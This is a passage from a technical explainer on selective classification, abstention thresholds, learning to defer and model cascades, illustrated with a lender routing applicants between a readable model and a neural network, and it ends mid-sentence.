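*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probability estimates are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class when they contain errors. The rule also assumes that every abstention carries the same penalty, but in a hybrid the penalty depends on whether the fallback model would get that case right.

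A probability near 0.5 is only one reason to abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model cannot tell the classes apart, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike anything in the training data. Logistic regression can give an applicant with a very unusual record a probability of 0.99 because the record lies far from the decision boundary. Catching such cases takes a separate check of how similar they are to past ones. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) mentions a medical system that abstains on patients younger than those in its training data.

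### The risk-coverage curve

Few organisations can quantify the cost of abstaining. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two alternatives that don't require this figure. The designer can cap selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. They report that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) found similar optimal strategies for these versions and the cost-based one.

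A designer who wants 80% coverage sets the confidence threshold at the score that 20% of the cases in a calibration set fall below.

Suppose the lender tests its model on ten past applicants who received loans, so it knows whether they repaid, and sorts them by score. Each row below shows what happens if the model answers for that applicant and everyone above them.

| Rank | Score | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
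|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.93 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.86 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.72 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.65 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

The last two columns trace the risk-coverage curve. Selective risk starts at zero, rises to 33% at the third applicant, falls to 14% after four more correct answers, and reaches 30% when the model answers everyone. Abstaining more does not always make the remaining answers safer. Here, reducing coverage from 70% to 30% more than doubles the selective risk. With real data there are thousands of cases and the curve is smoother, but it can still have a bump at low coverage.

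Chow's rule with a rejection penalty of 0.1 would answer the five highest-scoring cases and get one wrong. That mistake might be bad luck, or the scores might be too high. How far a lender can trust a risk measured on a calibration set is a separate statistical question.

The rule also differs from a limit on average risk. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) states it for a target error rate $\epsilon$, rejecting any case where the best answer has a probability below $1-\epsilon$. If the probabilities are right, each answer has a risk of at most $\epsilon$, so the average risk is usually well below $\epsilon$. A lender that only needs to keep its average error rate to 10% can therefore set the threshold below 0.9. For example, if half its answers had a probability of 0.99 and half had 0.85, the average risk would be 8%.

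### Answering without ever being wrong

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the trade-off a general theory. Their selective classifier is a pair $(f, g)$, where $f(x)$ is the answer to case $x$ and $g(x)$ is the probability of giving that answer instead of abstaining. With $\ell$ as the loss from a wrong answer,

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(X)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{E[g(X)]}.$$

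Each combination of risk and coverage is a point on a plane, and a point is achievable if some learning algorithm does at least that well with high probability. Research on standard machine learning deals with the edge where coverage is 100%. El-Yaniv and Wiener concentrated on the edge where the risk must be zero with certainty. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that one of the candidate classifiers is perfect.

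El-Yaniv and Wiener's strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits all the training data and answers only when all of these rules agree. Suppose applicants default exactly when they have at least $k$ missed payments, for some unknown $k$. In the training data, nobody with two or fewer defaulted and everybody with five or more did, so $k$ is 3, 4 or 5. All three candidates agree on applicants with up to two missed payments and on those with five or more. The strategy abstains on applicants with three or four, where the candidates disagree. When it answers, it cannot be wrong, because the true rule is one of the candidates. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with zero risk can have higher coverage.

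If the number of candidates is finite, the share of cases the strategy rejects shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training cases. With infinitely many candidates, the strategy may reject every case. For some distributions, any learner that must never err has to do so, even with linear classifiers. But linear classifiers have a coverage guarantee for particular distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves. The check is also easy to run for linear classifiers. The algorithm adds the new case to the training data first as a positive and then as a negative, and tests each time whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. If it can both times, the algorithm abstains.

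Lending violates the noise-free assumption, since two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops that assumption and shows that a learner can match the best classifier in its class if it may abstain on a region that shrinks as data accumulates. The strategy that achieves this is computationally impractical, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximated it. Most working systems instead compare a score to a threshold, so how well they choose when to abstain depends heavily on the score.

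### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. It ranks well if wrong answers have lower scores than right ones. A score can have either property without the other.

Declining to answer below a score threshold lowers the error rate only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 700 of 1,000 applicants right and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold makes it answer either every case or none. A second model with the same accuracy might give half its answers 0.75 and get 375 of those 500 right, and give the other half 0.65 and get 325 right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but answering only the top half lowers the error rate from 30% to only 25%. If a third model gave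 all 700 right answers a score of 0.52 and all 300 wrong ones 0.51, its scores would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between them would give 70% coverage with no errors.

Whether the scores must be calibrated depends on how the lender sets the threshold. If the lender derives it from a cost using Chow's rule, the scores must be calibrated, so that 0.9 means a 90% probability. If the lender picks the threshold by measuring coverage or errors on a calibration set, only the order of the scores matters.

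Recalibration often improves abstention less than people hope. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that if a correction keeps the scores in the same order, the model still answers the same cases at each coverage level. Histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in a range with one value, can make abstention worse because it creates ties.

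Temperature scaling, the most common correction for neural networks, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This can change how cases rank by confidence, but only when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose one case has raw outputs of 3, 2 and −10, and another has 3, 1 and 1. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79, but dividing the outputs by 2 changes these to 0.62 and 0.58, so the first case now ranks higher. In experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but hardly changed how well the models abstained.

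### Summing up the curve in one number

To compare confidence scores without choosing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. This is the selective risk averaged over all coverages, and lower is better. For the ten applicants it is 0.187. If the three mistakes had been at the bottom of the ranking, it would be 0.065.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) that AURC gives far too much weight to mistakes with high scores. A mistake at rank 1 counts in every row of the table, including the top rows, where it is divided by very few answers. With ten cases, a mistake at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the AURC, while a mistake at rank 10 adds 0.01.

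A model can be less accurate than another and worse at ranking its answers, yet have a better (lower) AURC. Suppose model A makes two mistakes in ten answers, at ranks 1 and 10, and model B makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Model B is less accurate. It also ranks worse, since a wrong answer outranks a right one in 57% of pairs, against 50% for A. But its AURC is 0.259, while A's is 0.303.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of mistakes by the number of all cases instead of the number of answered ones. They call the result generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. AUGRC is the rate of undetected mistakes, averaged over all thresholds. A mistake at rank 1 now counts ten times as much as one at rank 10, compared with 29 times before. Model A scores 0.11 and model B 0.18, so the two models are again in the right order.

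The choice of metric can change which method looks best. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the method with lower accuracy and worse ranking had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of confident mistakes, out of 446, on ambiguous or mislabeled pictures.

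A lender with a fixed threshold needs the selective risk and the generalized risk at that threshold, not the area under a risk-coverage curve. Selective risk is the error rate among automatic decisions, which matters to an applicant who receives one. Generalized risk is the share of all applicants who receive a wrong automatic decision, so it measures the total damage. At 80% coverage and a selective risk of 5%, 400 of 10,000 applicants get a wrong answer that nobody reviews, which is a generalized risk of 4%.

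### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

If a model gets a share $a$ of all cases right, the best possible ranking puts those cases first. Its accuracy is then 100% up to a coverage of $a$ and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. For the ten applicants, the ideal accuracy at 80% coverage is 0.7/0.8 = 87.5%, and the real one is 75%. Rabanser and Papernot study this gap and trace it to five sources:

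- Some outcomes are unpredictable from the available features. On photographs whose labels people disagreed about, the accuracy-coverage curve was lower.
- The model may be too simple for the task. A small network had larger gaps than two bigger ones, both on CIFAR-100 and on a set of car photographs.
- The score may rank the cases badly. Averaging five separately trained networks, known as a deep ensemble, reduced the gap most.
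- The test set is finite, which adds random variation of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ cases.
- Training may stop short of the best solution, or the cases in use may differ from those in training. The gap grew as the researchers corrupted images more severely, and also when a cancer detector moved to a different hospital's data.

They bound the gap by the sum of five matching terms, which they call an error budget. For two-class problems, however, the formula for the second term is flawed because it compares the chance that the model's answer is right with the chance that the true answer is "positive". These are equal whenever the model answers "positive", so the term is zero even if that answer is bad. Suppose 30% of applicants default regardless of their features, and a model predicts default for everybody. At 30% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 30%,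 a gap of 70 points. The noise term is 30 points and the terms for simplicity and ranking are zero, so the bound fails.

Repairing the bound by measuring how much less often the model is right than the best possible answer would be makes the ranking term unnecessary. The noise and simplicity terms then already add up to the whole selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. The five sources are useful as a checklist, and the experiments that vary them separately are better evidence than their sum.

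Two of the remedies would make a hybrid less transparent. A more powerful model is harder to read, and an ensemble of five networks is harder still. The lender could keep its readable model for the decisions and use the ensemble only for confidence scores, but then its router would be opaque.

### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Abstention can improve average accuracy while making results worse for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) tested this on five datasets in which models tend to learn a misleading shortcut. In one set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients nobody has diagnosed or treated.

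Jones and colleagues trained standard models without information about groups, varied the confidence threshold, and measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and shortcut. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The group with the lowest accuracy fared differently:

- On CelebA, where the task is to tell hair colour and the shortcut is gender, its accuracy fell. The more confident the model was about members of this group, the more often it was wrong.
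- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, its accuracy rose in places and fell in others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage went from 100% to 50%. But the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

They also compared each model with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions, but with those predictions spread at random over the groups. The real models did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the worst group. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

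Jones and colleagues explain how abstaining affects accuracy in terms of the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero. If a group's margins follow a bell curve centred above zero, this removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so accuracy rises. If the centre is below zero, accuracy falls. For example, suppose two groups have margins centred at 1 and −0.25, both with a standard deviation of 1. With no abstention, the model gets 84% of the first group and 40% of the second right. If it abstains on all margins between −1 and 1, it gets 96% and 32% of the remaining cases right. They prove that the same pattern holds for a broad family of symmetric distributions, with the dividing line at 50% accuracy before abstention.

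A hybrid never sends these confident mistakes to the fallback model, so improving that model won't correct them. A lender would have to compute coverage and selective risk for each group to find them, because an overall risk-coverage curve won't show them.

Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changes how the model is trained, before it abstains on any cases. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. With this training, the groups started from similar accuracies, and abstaining improved accuracy for the worst group on every dataset, though that group still lagged slightly on the bird and X-ray datasets. The method needs group labels during training, which many organisations don't have.

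Rabanser and Papernot discuss multicalibration, which requires a model's confidence scores to match how often it is right, within many subgroups as well as overall. If a model is right 40% of the time on one of these subgroups, its scores there could not average 0.9. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that strong multicalibration is equivalent to a model accurately predicting its own errors. This suggests testing the scores by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the scores do, the ranking of answers by confidence could be improved. They did not test whether multicalibration closes gaps like those on CelebA, and it can only help groups that the subgroups capture.

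### Language models

A loan model chooses between two answers, and the lender eventually learns whether each loan it granted was repaid. A language model can word the same correct answer in thousands of ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on abstention in language models and sorts the reasons for abstaining into three kinds. The query may be unanswerable, for example because it is ambiguous or asks for something nobody could know. The model may lack the knowledge to answer. Or an answer may conflict with human values, such as safety or privacy.

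They score each of these from 0 to 1. The model should refuse outright if any score is 0 and answer in full if all are 1. Otherwise, the system's designer chooses how to combine the scores, and the model may partially abstain, for example by refusing and then offering a guess.

A router should distinguish between the three reasons for not answering, because they call for different actions. If the first model lacks the knowledge, a stronger model may have it. A stronger model cannot answer an unanswerable question, though, and an ambiguous query should go back to the user. A request that the first model refused as dangerous should not simply go to a more capable model.

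Models can be trained to abstain, but they then tend to abstain too often. Developers can replace a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and train it further on the result. Wen and colleagues report that this improves abstention but can also make models refuse questions they could have answered. Training on preferences between pairs of responses can reduce these needless refusals, unless the preferences favour caution. Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns to abstain on one kind of task will do so on others.

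Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train for the ranking directly. Their models write an answer followed by a confidence between 0 and 1. The usual training method, RLVR, rewards only right answers. An existing variant, RLCR, also subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which encourages calibration. The new method, RLSR, sorts a batch of $n$ answers by confidence and gives the answer at rank $r$, counted from the least confident, a reward of $+\alpha$ if it is right and $-\alpha$ if it is wrong, where

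$$\alpha = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-r+1}.$$

In a batch of ten, the least confident answer has a weight of 0.1 and the most confident 2.93. These are the AURC weights multiplied by ten, so the method shares AURC's emphasis on top-ranked mistakes, which Traub and colleagues criticise, and a few wrong labels in the training data could distort it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, after training on questions that require combining several facts. Calibration error is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy.

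| Training | AURC | Calibration error | Accuracy at 10% coverage | Accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| RLVR (right answers) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 41.8% |
| RLCR (adds calibration) | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 50.4% |
| RLSR (ranking) | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 57.2% |

The best-calibrated model was not the best at abstaining. To check that the improvement came from the confidences, Luo and colleagues looked only at questions that all three trained models got right or all three got wrong. The model with ordinary training had an average confidence of 1.00 when right and 0.98 when wrong. The averages were 0.45 and 0.39 with calibration training, and 0.89 and 0.52 with RLSR. On six other datasets, RLSR lowered the AURC from 0.44 to 0.41 compared with the untrained model, while the other two methods raised it. RLSR also performed best with a second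 model, Llama-3.1-8B, and after training on mathematics.

Results on medical exam questions were much less encouraging. The models got between 57% and 59% right when they answered everything, and Luo and colleagues set a target of 75%. They chose each threshold on 1,272 questions and tested it on another 1,273. The model with ordinary training did not reach the target at any threshold. The model with calibration training reached 81.0% on the first set but only 72.2% on the second, at 1.4% coverage. RLSR got 78.9% on both, at 3.0% coverage.

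Those percentages are 13 right out of about 18 questions and 30 out of about 38, so chance could easily explain the difference. At 3% coverage, a router would send the other 97% of questions to the fallback. Luo and colleagues expect a stronger model to raise the coverage. Their method also needs a program to check each answer during training, which rules out open-ended writing and long conversations for now.

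## Deciding whether the second model will do better

Low confidence suggests that the first model may be wrong, but doesn't show whether the fallback would be right. Under Chow's rule, a model abstains when its chance of error exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. For a freelancer whose income swings from month to month, both the lender's readable model and its neural network may do little better than chance. If the lender sends her to the network anyway, she loses her explanation without getting a more accurate decision.

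### The rule for two models

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and using the fallback costs $c$. For a particular case, let $p_1$ be the chance that the first model is right and $p_2$ the chance that the fallback is right. If the first model answers, the expected loss is $1-p_1$. If the fallback answers, it is $1-p_2+c$. Passing the case on is therefore better exactly when

$$p_2 - p_1 > c.$$

A router can choose separately for each case, so applying this inequality to every case gives the lowest possible total loss. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove this for cascades, and the algebra is the same for a hybrid, where $c$ is the penalty for losing a readable decision.

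Here are two applicants, with $c = 0.05$:

| Applicant | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Gain, $p_2 - p_1$ | Loss if kept | Loss if passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The first model should handle applicant A and pass B to the second model, for a total loss of 0.46. A confidence threshold between 0.60 and 0.85 passes on A instead, because the first model's confidence is lower for A. The total loss is then 0.58, which is worse than passing on both applicants (0.49) or neither (0.55).

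A wrong routing decision loses the difference between the gain from the second model and the penalty for using it, which is 0.03 for case A and 0.09 for case B. So routing errors matter less for near-ties than for cases like B.

Nobody knows $p_1$ and $p_2$ for a single applicant, but a tree makes it easy to estimate their averages over a leaf. The test for whether a leaf should defer applies this rule to those averages by comparing the leaf's past mistakes with the network's.

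### When a confidence threshold is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on $p_1$ is as good as the best rule at every deferral rate if sorting the cases by $p_1$ gives the same order as sorting them by $p_1 - p_2$. The simplest example is a fallback that is equally reliable on every case. If $p_2$ is always 0.95 and $c$ is 0.05, the rule is to defer when $p_1$ is below 0.90. If the fallback is always right, the rule becomes Chow's rule.

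A threshold on $p_1$ can also be the best rule when the fallback's reliability varies, as long as it varies in step with the first model's. If the fallback halves the chance of error on every case, the gain is $(1-p_1)/2$, and the best threshold at $c = 0.05$ is again 0.90. Applicants A and B don't fit this condition, because A has the lower $p_1$ but sending B to the fallback gains much more.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which they expected a threshold to fail.

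The first case used a specialist as the fallback. It paired a small network trained on all the classes in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a larger network trained on every photograph from the 119 dog classes and a varying share of the others. When the larger network had trained on all the photographs, a rule that used both networks' confidence did hardly better than a threshold on the small network's confidence alone. When the larger network had trained on only 4% or 2% of the non-dog photographs, the threshold did clearly worse than the rule, because it sent on any picture the small network was unsure of, including many that the dog specialist was bad at.

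Noisy labels cause a different kind of waste. The researchers gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Neither model can learn these classes. The first model is therefore unsure about images from them, and a threshold passes those images to a fallback that does no better. A lender should probably worry about this failure most, because defaults depend partly on bad luck that no model can predict.

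They also trained both models on data where some classes had 500 pictures and the rest had 50, then tested them on the same number of pictures from each class. The larger network did better on the rare classes. Deferring therefore helped more with some classes than with others, and the first model's confidence did not reflect this.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that confidence thresholds are generally suboptimal unless the first model is the best possible classifier. Readable models such as short rule lists and small linear models rarely meet that condition, so their scores may not even correctly rank cases by how likely the model is to be wrong.

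Evenness of the fallback also limits what a designer can lose by growing a tree without regard to the fallback and choosing its deferring leaves afterwards. Schwartz and colleagues prove that at any deferral rate, such a tree's error rate exceeds that of the best possible tree by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{8}(1+2\epsilon)^2 + \delta + \alpha.$$

$\epsilon$ is how far the tree falls short of the best tree that never defers, $\delta$ is the error from choosing the deferring leaves imperfectly, and $\alpha$ measures how much the opaque model's accuracy varies between regions. The guarantee is loose, since it allows a gap of 12.5 percentage points even when all three are zero. A second version is tighter if some tree does well without deferring. Still, the guarantee shows that a designer should check whether the opaque model is much better in some regions than in others before ignoring it.

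### Estimating the gain

The most direct way to compare the two models is to run both on every case. A cascade can't do this and still save computation, because it saves computation by not running the second model on easy cases. A hybrid could, since it limits use of the network to keep decisions readable. But the network's output would help decide which applicants the rules handle, so the rules would no longer be sufficient explanations.

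Jitkrittum and colleagues instead train a small network that uses the first model's outputs to predict the gain from deferring. They run both models on held-out labelled cases and record +1 if only the fallback is right, −1 if only the first model is right, and 0 otherwise. Among similar cases, these numbers average $p_2 - p_1$, so a network trained to predict them estimates the difference used in the rule. In all three difficult situations, routers of this kind beat a confidence threshold over a range of deferral rates.

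Routers can also overfit. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the non-dog photographs, its advantage was harder to predict, and the router fit noise in its training data even though its two hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units. If the first model's outputs don't help predict where the fallback fails, the best available estimate of $p_2$ is a constant, and the routing rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

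Data for such a router are easy to collect when the fallback is a model, because the designer can run the model on every labelled case, whereas a human expert would have to be paid for each answer. But the cases must be new to the fallback, or the router will send it the ones the fallback has memorised, as Heile and colleagues found with their trees.

### Learning to defer

The methods so far keep both models fixed and learn only the router. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposes learning to defer, in which the first model and the router are trained to account for the fallback's strengths and weaknesses. The fallback is a decision-maker that the designer can't change, such as a doctor or a proprietary black box. Training minimises the loss of the whole system, which is the first model's loss on the cases it answers plus the fallback's loss on the rest. If the fallback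 has the same loss on every case, the problem reduces to ordinary abstention with a constant penalty for abstaining.

One example is a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the kind without pigment. Ordinary abstention would pass all such cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the model should answer despite its low confidence.

Madras and colleagues used the COMPAS data on reoffending to simulate a decision-maker who was unreliable about younger defendants, by reversing 30% of the answers about them. This decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two beat either alone, because the trained system deferred more often on older defendants, where the decision-maker was reliable. The simulated decision-maker also knew which defendants had gone on to commit violent crimes, so the size of the benefit means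 little.

Lowering the total number of mistakes doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones fall evenly across groups. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, measured this with a classifier that screened tweets for hate speech and offensive language. The rate at which the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For a simulated expert, the difference was 3 points. A system that gave each tweet to whichever of the two seemed more likely to be right had a difference of 44.9 points, about twice the classifier's.

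### Why a small first model should train with its fallback

The obvious procedure is to train the first model to be as accurate as possible, train another model to predict when the fallback is right, and send each case to whichever of the first model and the fallback is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this can fail badly when the first model comes from a small family of models, because such a model can't be good at everything and should concentrate on the cases the fallback handles poorly.

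Suppose the lender has 600 salaried applicants and 400 freelancers, and its readable model is a single cut-off on savings. The right cut-off is 1,000 for salaried applicants and 5,000 for freelancers.

- A cut-off of 1,000 gets all 600 salaried applicants and 240 freelancers right, 840 in total.
- A cut-off of 5,000 gets all 400 freelancers and 420 salaried applicants right, 820 in total.

Trained alone, the readable model picks 1,000. Suppose the network also gets all the salaried applicants and 240 of the freelancers right, and the router knows only which group an applicant belongs to. Then deferring either group gains nothing, and the system stays at 840 correct. But if the readable model uses 5,000 and the router sends every salaried applicant to the network, the system gets all 1,000 applicants right. If each deferral counts as 0.05 of a mistake, the 600 deferrals count as 30 mistakes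 but avoid 160, so the best system uses 5,000 even though that makes the readable model less accurate on its own.

### Why training needs a substitute loss

The goal is to minimise the number of mistakes the whole system makes, plus a penalty for deferring. Neural networks and linear models usually learn by small adjustments that each lower the loss a little. A count of mistakes can't guide these adjustments, because a tiny adjustment usually leaves every answer unchanged, and when an answer does change, it flips suddenly.

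Other methods face a deeper, computational obstacle. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies systems in which the classifier and the router are both linear, meaning that each compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off. Even when some pair makes no mistakes, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does even slightly better than a coin flip, unless NP = RP, which few complexity theorists believe. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

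The proof uses a fallback that answers "no" to everything. The system then answers "yes" only if the router keeps the case and the classifier answers "yes". Training the pair therefore means finding two regions, each with a flat boundary, whose overlap contains exactly the positive cases. Earlier work had shown that this problem is hard.

Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smoother function that is easier to minimise. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer, including "defer", a probability $q$, and the loss on a case with the correct answer $y$ is

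$$-\log q_y - \mathbb{1}[\text{the fallback is right}]\,\log q_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards probability on the correct answer. The second rewards probability on "defer", but only when the second model's answer is correct. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the loss is lowest when each answer's $q$ is its true probability divided by $1+p_2$, and the $q$ for "defer" is $p_2/(1+p_2)$. For applicant B, with a 0.85 chance of repaying, these are 0.427 for "repays", 0.075 for "defaults" and 0.497 for "defer", so the system defers. This version has no penalty for deferring and would defer on applicant A too, but Mozannar and Sontag also give a more general loss that can include a penalty.

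A surrogate loss is called consistent, or Bayes-consistent, if minimizing it also minimizes the true loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate loss is consistent.

### What consistency means for a readable router

The definition of consistency assumes the model can be any function. A designer who wants a readable system searches among only a few simple ones, and the simple function with the lowest surrogate loss may not make the fewest mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag warn that consistency "might not guarantee much" in this situation. They cite a result about ordinary linear classifiers trained on convex surrogates, which include most of the usual losses. If even the best linear classifier makes some mistakes, the trained one can have an arbitrarily high error rate.

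They showed the problem in an experiment on 200 artificial datasets with two groups each. They gave the fallback the best possible answers on one group and allowed only linear models. Their consistent loss did no better than training the parts separately. They then changed the loss so that the model no longer had to learn the correct answer on cases the fallback got right, and this version was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than separate training. A linear model was too simple to fit both groups, and the change let it concentrate on the group the fallback handled less well.

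Later work looked for guarantees that take the model family into account. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) set out the two main ones:

- Realizable $H$-consistency means that if some system in the family $H$ makes no mistakes, minimising the surrogate within the family finds such a system. Mozannar and colleagues showed that the earlier surrogates lack this property and proposed one that has it. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) then gave losses that have this property and ordinary consistency as well.
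- An $H$-consistency bound limits how far a system's true loss can be from the best in the family, given how far its surrogate loss is from the best. It holds for any data. But the bound includes an extra term that is guaranteed to vanish only when the family contains every function, so even a perfectly minimised surrogate may leave a gap.

Neither guarantee helps the lender much. The first never applies because no short rule list predicts every default, and the extra term in the second may be large for a small family.

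For readable models, it is better to count the mistakes directly. HybridCORELS does this for rule lists, and a tree with fixed leaves needs only a comparison at each leaf. For linear models, Mozannar and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial solvers can solve exactly. The designer can add a limit on the deferral rate or require equal error rates across groups. The linear-model method works only for moderately sized datasets, but exact search is most practical for small model families, where the consistency guarantee is weakest.

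### Several fallbacks and fixed models

When there are several fallbacks, the best rule is to choose whichever of them, or the first model, has the lowest expected loss. Mao and colleagues extended realizable $H$-consistency to this setting, both for training the first model together with the router and for fitting a router to existing models.

Adding a "defer" answer for every fallback can make training worse, even with a consistent loss. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, traced part of the problem to the way Mozannar and Sontag's loss extends to several fallbacks. The extended loss adds a term for each fallback that is right, so a case that six of eight fallbacks get right has seven terms and seven times the weight it would have in ordinary training. These are mostly easy cases, where routing matters least.

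One remedy is to estimate the probability of each answer in the usual way and separately estimate each fallback's chance of being right. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 32 largely redundant simulated fallbacks, a system trained this way was 91.9% accurate, compared with 90.8% for a classifier that never deferred. With an earlier loss function, accuracy fell from 86.0% with 8 fallbacks to 78.3% with 32.

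But for a small readable model, this remedy would bring back the problem with the savings cut-off. The part of the loss that trains the classifier no longer depends on the fallbacks, so training doesn't push the classifier to specialise in what they do badly. The lender's model would again end up with a cut-off of 1,000. Separate estimates suit a large network, which has the capacity to do well on every group.

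Routing is hard even with good estimates. Montreuil and colleagues used five trained models as fallbacks on Covertype, which involves predicting forest type from map data. A router that always chose a correct model when there was one would have beaten the best single model by 9.8 points. Their system got 93.4% right, while its own classifier scored 94.1%, so deferring apparently made it slightly worse.

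An organisation that already has both models can leave them unchanged and fit only the router. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, do this by reweighting the data twice, once towards the cases where the first model does well and once towards those where the fallback does. The router defers a case that is sufficiently more typical of the fallback's version of the data than of the first model's. In one form of the method, this is equivalent to the two-model rule. The router produces a score, so the organisation can change the deferral rate by moving a threshold on that score, without retraining. In the experiments, the method was competitive with existing ones and more robust to corrupted data.

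Labelled cases may still be scarce, and a router can need more of them than a classifier does. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) use unlabelled cases to correct a router after training. Their method computes a confidence interval for how much switching models would reduce the expected loss on a case. If the interval is narrower than the gap between the best option and the next best, the method finds the best model with high probability. That gap is 0.09 for applicant B and 0.03 for applicant A, so A needs an interval a third as wide, although a wrong choice for A adds only a third as much expected loss.

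## Cascades and routers for language models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *FrugalGPT* that the fees companies charge for access to language models could differ by a factor of a hundred. Many questions don't need the most expensive model, so a customer can save money by working out which ones do. A cascade decides this by judging the cheaper model's answer, while a router in the narrow sense judges only the question.

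### Judging the answer

FrugalGPT is an early cascade of commercial language models. It works like this:

1. Send the question to the first model in the chain, usually a cheap one.
2. Let a small scoring model read the question and the answer together and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the answer is to be right.
3. If the score is above the threshold for that point in the chain, return the answer. If not, send the question to the next model.
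4. Return the last model's answer whatever its score.

A separate model produces the score, so the cascade doesn't depend on the probability the first model gives to its own wording. Training chooses the models, their order and the thresholds together, within a budget. Chen and colleagues matched the accuracy of GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, at up to 98% lower cost, or improved on it by 4% at the same cost. A cascade can beat its own best model because cheaper models sometimes correctly answer questions that the expensive one gets wrong.

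The saving depends on the price gap. If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per question, the expensive one $c_2$, and the deferral rate is $d$, then the average cost is $c_1 + d\,c_2$, leaving out the scoring model. This is less than always using the expensive model only if

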